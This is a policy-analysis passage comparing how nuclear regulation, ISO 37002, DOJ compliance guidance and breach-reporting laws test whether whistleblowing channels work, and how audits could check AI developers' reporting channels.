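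Stronger enforcement can cost much more. By late 2003, the owner of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had replaced the reactor's damaged head, but the NRC didn't allow a restart because the company hadn't made enough progress on its safety culture. The reactor stayed shut until spring 2004, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*. An outside firm's survey found that 70% of the plant's workers felt free to raise concerns with management. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, points out that a similar share of the regulator's own staff, 69%, were willing to use its formal processes for dissent. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why 70% can't serve as a general pass mark.

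Regulators can also have an interest in a low count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* notes that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad. An agency without regulatory powers can run the channel instead, as NASA does for aviation. This may make people more willing to report, but the government has to pay for another office, and the regulator may not be able to use the reports to punish anyone.

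### Which standards ask for evidence that a channel works

Existing standards differ in whether they ask for proof that a channel works, and in who has to provide it.

| Standard or guidance | Status | Evidence of performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems | Voluntary | Recommends internal audits and management reviews |
| Transparency International's framework | Voluntary | Indicators that the organisation collects about itself |
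| US Justice Department's guidance on compliance programmes | Prosecutors use it when they investigate a company | Asks whether staff use the hotline and whether the company tests it |
| NRC guidance of 2005 | Voluntary | Suggests indicators, surveys and interviews |
| NRC inspections | Part of the regulation of reactors | Inspectors check for themselves |

ISO 37002 is the least demanding. According to PECB's *ISO 37002:2021 Whistleblowing management systems*, a description by a company that offers training and certification, the standard uses "should" throughout its guidelines. An organisation can therefore follow it without showing an outsider that any report got through.

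The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to consider whether a compliance programme works in practice when they decide on charges and penalties. They may ask whether anyone has used the hotline, whether the company tests if employees know about it and feel comfortable using it, and whether the company checks the hotline by "tracking a report from start to finish". They may also ask whether the company does anything that discourages reporting. A company with a hotline that receives no reports would need good answers. But the guidance is explicitly not a checklist, and prosecutors use it only in criminal investigations, so an AI incident that breaks no criminal law wouldn't lead to these questions.

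Nuclear inspection comes closest to requiring evidence before anything has gone wrong. Every two years, NRC inspectors must confirm that a reactor site has a safety-conscious work environment and evaluate the operator's own audits. If the operator has commissioned an independent review of its safety culture, inspectors can also check whether the operator's planned fixes are good enough. After serious performance problems, the NRC can carry out its own assessment, in which its staff watch people at work and read the site's reviews from the past five years.

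*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* compares reporting in nine industries and cites a study that judges reporting laws by their results, though it doesn't set a performance standard. The study, of US data breaches, found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report breaches to the state's attorney general. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. An AI regulator could similarly track complaints and damage that it learns about from sources other than its reporting channel, though it would need far more incidents than the ten-developer regime would produce.

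None of these standards requires an AI developer to prove that its channel works before something goes wrong. Illinois's coming audits of frontier developers could be a chance to check this. During a single visit, an auditor could send test reports, choose which staff to interview and search a sample of agent logs.
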